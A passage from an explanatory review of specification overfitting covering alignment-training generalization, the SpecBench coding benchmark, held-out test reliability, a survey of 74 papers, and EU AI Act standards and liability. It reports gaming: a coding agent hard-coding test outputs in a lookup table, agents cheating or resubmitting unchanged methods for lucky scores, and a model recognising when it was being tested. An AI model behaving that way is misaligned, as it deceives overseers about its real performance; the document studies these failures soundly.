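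Training on three million tokens (word fragments) of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice produced the same gain as training on about 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling those in the test. The model trained on the advice conversations also did better on the held-out assessment.

One of their comparisons is evidence that using training material unlike the test is not enough. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave. Without the rewriting, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than the original 22%. The quality of the responses therefore accounted for much of the improvement in both datasets. Distance from the test is still useful because it makes the test result more believable. A model that has only practised giving advice can't have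 improved by getting used to the format of the misconduct tests.

Anthropic's released models also fit this account, but they are weaker evidence because they differ in many ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on lookalike dilemmas, reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not train on such dilemmas.

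The problem persisted after these experiments. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of an Anthropic research team, that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

There is also good evidence on the other side. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for ways to fix ten failures in small models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents optimized three to five benchmarks for each failure. For every benchmark $b$, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved,

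$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b},$$

and combined these fractions in a geometric mean. If a method left even one benchmark at or below its starting level, its overall score was zero. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the gains did not generalize.

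Optimizing directly for several different measures of a requirement at once can therefore also improve results on tests held out of training. However, an untrained model is easy to beat, and the researchers checked for side effects with only three tests of general ability. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the study that other abilities may have got worse without anyone noticing.

### Programs that pass the visible tests

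Software makes the comparison easier, because a program either passes a test or fails it. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents got a written specification and a set of visible tests that check one feature at a time. The held-out tests combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a held-out test might ask for both in one query. The measure of interest is the gap in pass rates,

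$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}.$$

Nearly every agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but the held-out scores varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between the two scores, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The relationship is loose ($R^2$ = 0.21), so size is a poor predictor of the gap on any particular task.

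Zhao and colleagues call the gap between visible and held-out scores reward hacking, and the term fits one case well. An agent asked to write a C compiler wrote a real one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. Later in the same run, it stored the correct outputs for the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search program running the agent kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler. This is specification overfitting in the full sense because the held-out score fell as the visible score rose.

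Most of the gaps come from ordinary bugs. By the researchers' own classification, deliberate exploits were rare, and far more programs failed because their features worked alone but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones because its grouping code couldn't find columns that its joining code had produced. Even an honest programmer who makes mistakes would leave a gap. If each feature works 95% of the time, independently of the others, a program will pass 95% of tests that use one feature but only about 81% of tests that need four.

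Stronger models had smaller gaps, which also suggests that inability explains much of the gap. In another experiment, the researchers added visible tests that combine features. If the agents had only lacked a reason to make features work together, these tests should have closed the gap. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database, but grew by 25 points for the C compiler and hardly changed for several other tasks. Even the database result is ambiguous, because the added tests resembled the held-out ones and may have partly served as practice for them.

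A single value of $\Delta$ can't distinguish between these causes, because it describes only one version of a program. A better sign of specification overfitting is a held-out score that falls as the visible score rises, as it did for the compiler. A gap that widens while both scores rise means only that the program is improving faster on the easier tests.

Outside SpecBench, a gap can also appear because nobody stated the requirement. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, asked 72 people to write short programs with ChatGPT-4o and ran hidden tests on the results. Participants who first had to specify details such as edge cases, forbidden behaviour and rules for breaking ties had 47.2% fewer failures than those who wrote no specification. A lighter template for goals, inputs and outputs reduced failures by only 8.7%. Unstated requirements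 matter less for SpecBench, whose specifications state that the features must work together.

The SpecBench results come from models such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, and their makers have since released stronger ones. Given the trend across models, gaps on these tasks have probably shrunk. But even the strongest models tested had gaps, and developers now give agents larger tasks, on which the worst gaps were bigger.

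### How held-out tests wear out

A held-out test is still a proxy for the requirement. The people who write it choose what to include, and they may share the blind spots of those who wrote the training tests. For example, HateCheck includes no harmless message with spaced-out letters for either training or held-out testing.

Systems may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda recounted that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour but recognised when it was being tested. Anthropic had trained this model, among others, on dilemmas resembling its misconduct tests. That training could have made such scenarios easier to recognise, in which case a new test in the same style would have the same weakness.

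Even a well-designed test loses value when developers use it to make decisions. Suppose a team scores 150 versions of a system on 100 held-out questions, and every version has a true pass rate of 70%. Chance alone typically moves a score by 4 or 5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 150 will score about 82% on average, and the team will see a 12-point improvement that doesn't exist. Versions of one system tend to miss the same questions, which reduces the false improvement but doesn't eliminate it.

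Agents can exploit the same noise. In the study of automated researchers, a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, and some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance.

Chen and colleagues stopped treating their withheld benchmark as a held-out test once they had used it to select methods. For each failure, they took the leading candidates and chose the one that scored best on that benchmark for further testing. For the final test they relied on Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. In a separate experiment on larger models, however, they had the agents optimize Petri scores directly, so Petri was no longer a held-out test for those models and an independent check would need a new one.

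## What the survey of 74 papers found and what it means for legal standards

To find out how often researchers use held-out tests and second metrics, Roth and colleagues surveyed 74 papers that propose or try to improve a specification metric.

### How the survey worked

The researchers searched DBLP, a database of computer science publications, for papers from 17 major AI conferences and journals. Most of the search terms paired a word such as "improve" or "evaluate" with one such as "fair" or "robust". Two searches, in December 2022 and August 2023, returned 1,172 papers published between 2018 and mid-2023, and the abstracts of 442 looked relevant. To keep the workload manageable, the researchers took the five most cited papers for each year in each of three fields: language, vision and everything else. This gave them 79 papers, since some counted for two fields and some years had fewer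 than five candidates. After reading these in full, they excluded five that did not fit, leaving 74.

Of the 74 papers, 62 try to improve a specification metric and the other 12 only measure one. Among the 62, 26 papers use only direct optimization, 27 use only indirect optimization and nine use both. Robustness is the most common requirement (44 papers), followed by fairness (19) and narrower capabilities such as handling negation (15).

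The survey grades each paper by how well its results could reveal specification overfitting.

| Grade | What the paper reports | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | Only one specification metric, the task metric, or one of each | 26 |
| Several specification metrics | For example, robustness to different types of attack | 42 |
| Closer study of the main task | For example, accuracy for the worst-served group as well as the average | 4 |
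| Both | Several specification metrics and a closer study of the task | 2 |

Of the 62 papers that try to improve a metric, 16 have no analysis and six leave out the task metric. So 46 offer some analysis, although the survey's introduction says that 48 papers study the effects of their attempted improvement. The figure of 48 is the total across all 74 papers and appears to include the papers that introduced CheckList and HateCheck, which only test systems.

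The lowest grade, "no analysis", is harsh. A paper gets it even if it reports accuracy next to a robustness score, because an average can hide losses on rare cases. But such a paper would still show any fall in overall accuracy, which is enough to meet the working condition for specification overfitting. Only six of the 62 papers omit the task metric, so at least ten of the 16 graded "no analysis" must include it.

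The grades also vary by requirement. By the survey's coding, well over half of the fairness papers have no analysis, compared with fewer than a third of the robustness papers. Fairness papers need the analysis more, because fairness metrics are known to conflict. If a paper reports only demographic parity and accuracy, readers can't tell what happened to calibration.

Only 30 of the 74 papers discuss the scope or limits of their metric or method, and 59 give no advice on how to use the metric during development. More than half of the 15 that do give advice are vague, for example recommending a metric as a supplement to ordinary evaluation without explaining how to combine the two. Some are more specific about data. CrowS-Pairs, which presents a collection of sentence pairs about stereotypes, recommends that developers use the collection to measure bias and not to train it away. Roth and colleagues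 found concrete advice on development in only one paper, the study of heart disease and statins by Pfohl and colleagues.

### Reading the counts

The survey measures whether researchers could have noticed specification overfitting, not how often it happened. The counts would be the same whether all 46 papers with some analysis had found damage or none had.

The share of papers with no analysis (35%) isn't a good estimate for AI research in general, because the sample is biased in different directions. Highly cited papers may be more careful than average, which would make the field look better than it is. But the equal quotas gave papers outside language and vision nearly a third of the sample, although they were only 12% of the relevant papers. That third includes almost all the fairness papers, which had poor grades.

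The search also ended before most research on today's language models. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) cover more of this period in *Measuring what Matters*. They used keywords and a language model to narrow down 46,114 conference papers published up to 2024, and 29 experts then reviewed the 445 papers that introduced a language-model benchmark. The experts looked for evidence of construct validity, meaning that a benchmark measures the quality it is meant to measure.

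Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered such evidence. Most defined the quality they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as the definition of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the other papers can't easily tell whether a better score reflects a real improvement or luck.

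Bean and colleagues also describe how a whole field can overfit to a benchmark even when no single developer means to. Researchers keep the methods that do well on a popular test and drop the others, so over time the methods still in use are the ones that suit that test. Their example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Models did significantly worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because some of the originals had leaked into the models' training data.

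Their review leaves out benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review, and for most papers a single expert did the main coding. When two experts coded the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Roth and colleagues don't give a comparable figure, although coders could easily disagree about whether optimization is "direct" or advice is "vague".

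### How a metric becomes a legal target

A metric's unstated limits matter more once companies need a good score to sell their products. Roth and colleagues expect the European Union's AI Act to create this need. Article 15 of the Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be appropriately accurate and robust, but doesn't specify how to measure either or what level is enough.

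The European Commission asks standards organisations to work out the details. A standard becomes "harmonised" once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, a system that meets a harmonised standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. If the organisations don't deliver a standard, Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt "common specifications" instead.

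Roth and colleagues argue that this arrangement depends on two unstated assumptions. The first is that every requirement has one or more metrics that measure it accurately. The second is that a company can adapt a system to meet the metric without harming the system's overall performance. The statin models and the reading-comprehension models are counterexamples to the second assumption. The Act lets the company choose how to improve its product, and a company whose product falls just short of a threshold has a strong incentive to tune it to the test.

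The first assumption is stronger than the Act requires, because a standard can prescribe a process instead of a score. According to the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, the presumption extends only to the requirements covered by a standard or the relevant part of one.

The Act also offers some protection against side effects. Article 15 covers accuracy as well as robustness, so a company that sacrificed most of a system's accuracy for robustness would break the same article. Article 9 requires companies to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life. These duties should catch a collapse in performance, but are less likely to catch a small loss concentrated in a group that the company doesn't measure separately.

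The Act treats fairness differently. It doesn't list fairness as a quality that systems must have, but Article 10(2)(f) and (g) require companies to look for biases in their data and take measures against them. Roth and colleagues think this duty could extend to a system's outputs, but the text explicitly covers only the data. If courts read it narrowly, companies may face no legal target for fair decisions, and neglect of fairness would be a bigger worry than overfitting.

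Under Article 51, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, and its developer then has extra duties. The Commission can add capability benchmarks to this test. If it did, developers would benefit from low scores, so checks for overfitting would have to look for hidden ability instead of exaggerated ability.

If a standard covers robustness to deliberate attacks but not to fog or poor lighting, a company that meets it gets only part of the presumption for robustness and may need other standards for the rest. Standards bodies therefore need to know how much of Article 15 a metric covers, which is hard to tell because most of the 74 papers don't explain what their metrics leave out.

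### The standards in December 2026

The argument is mostly a prediction, because the standards that would contain such metrics don't exist yet. In 2023, the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the standards organisations missed the April 2025 deadline and its extension to August 2025. They have completed one harmonised standard, EN 18286, and are still developing the rest.

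EN 18286 covers quality management under Article 17, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life. It governs how a company works and doesn't set a score for fairness or robustness. A company could still comply only on paper, but that would be a different failure from tuning a model to a metric.

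The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives late standards as one reason for postponing the Act's high-risk duties. These were due to apply in August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Commission had proposed linking the start date to the readiness of standards and other support, but the final text has fixed dates, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. The duties could therefore take effect before a robustness standard is ready. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the reform only gives the EU more time.

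Roth and colleagues also ask whether citizens have enough protection when standards bodies make decisions of this kind. EU courts accept such delegation, and it is common for other products, but the consequences of choosing a metric for AI are harder to predict. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration by EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards organisations work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

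### The case for standards

Without a standard, companies would still use metrics, but each would choose its own. A lender could try several and report whichever made its model look best, as in the mortgage experiments. A shared standard limits that choice, and critics can focus on it instead of on each company's metric.

Standards also tell companies what regulators expect of them, which CEN-CENELEC argues gives them legal certainty. The European Parliament and Council add that timely standards reduce the risk of countries applying the law differently, and they expect joint standards for AI and product safety to save small companies money. Consumers may benefit too. ANEC, which represents them in European standard-setting, contributed to EN 18286, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) presents that standard as a way to turn legal requirements into processes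 that people can verify.

An authority can also rebut the presumption of conformity by showing that a system meets the standard but fails the legal requirement. Article 79 of the Act lists shortcomings in harmonised standards as a possible reason for such a failure. Article 82 lets authorities act against a system that complies with the Act but still poses a risk. But authorities need evidence to use these powers, and a company's results on the standard's own tests are unlikely to provide it. Authorities would have to run other tests or wait until people are harmed.

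### Who pays when a compliant system causes harm

Roth and colleagues feared that liability law would make standards even more powerful. Part of their argument is out of date, because it relied on two proposals from 2022 and the Commission withdrew one of them, the AI Liability Directive, in 2025. That directive would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's breach of its duties caused what its AI system did.

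The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider safety requirements when they decide whether a product is defective. They presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Meeting a standard will therefore help a company in court, but the company can still lose.

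Roth and colleagues also pointed to a defence for companies whose products are defective because they comply with mandatory rules. Article 11 of the final Directive keeps a version of this defence. The defence probably won't protect a company that tuned its system to a harmonised standard, because such standards are voluntary and the company could have met the legal requirement in another way.

A bigger gap is in the harms that the Directive covers. People can claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination alone. If a hiring system has a good fairness score and still treats an applicant unfairly, the applicant will have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

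### Acting on the authors' advice

Roth and colleagues ask people who propose a metric to explain how it differs from the quality they want to measure, and how developers should use it to choose between systems. The first request is easy to meet, and the checklist from Bean and colleagues breaks it into steps such as listing the aspects a benchmark excludes. The second is harder because the right choice often depends on the use, as it did for statins.

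They write that reviewers should reward papers for stating a metric's limits instead of treating this as a weakness. Conferences could easily add a question about scope to their review forms, although authors may answer it with boilerplate.

The survey's most practical advice is that researchers who develop new training methods should measure the effects on other metrics, including the task metric, and keep some metrics out of training. The BELUGA experiments had already shown how to do this, and the main drawback is the extra computing time.

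The survey's only advice to regulators and standards bodies is to be aware of the bad incentives that a narrow set of metrics can create. This would count as vague under the survey's own classification. Standards bodies could go further while the robustness standard is still in development. They could require companies to report several kinds of test alongside accuracy for each relevant group, and ask an independent body to keep some tests secret and replace them regularly.

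Someone outside the company would have to run secret tests, and the Act rarely provides for this. Among the uses in Annex III, outside bodies currently have a role in assessing only biometric systems, as the European Parliament and Council note. A company that sells hiring software will assess its own product, so it can tune its system to all the tests unless the standard gives an outsider control of some of them.
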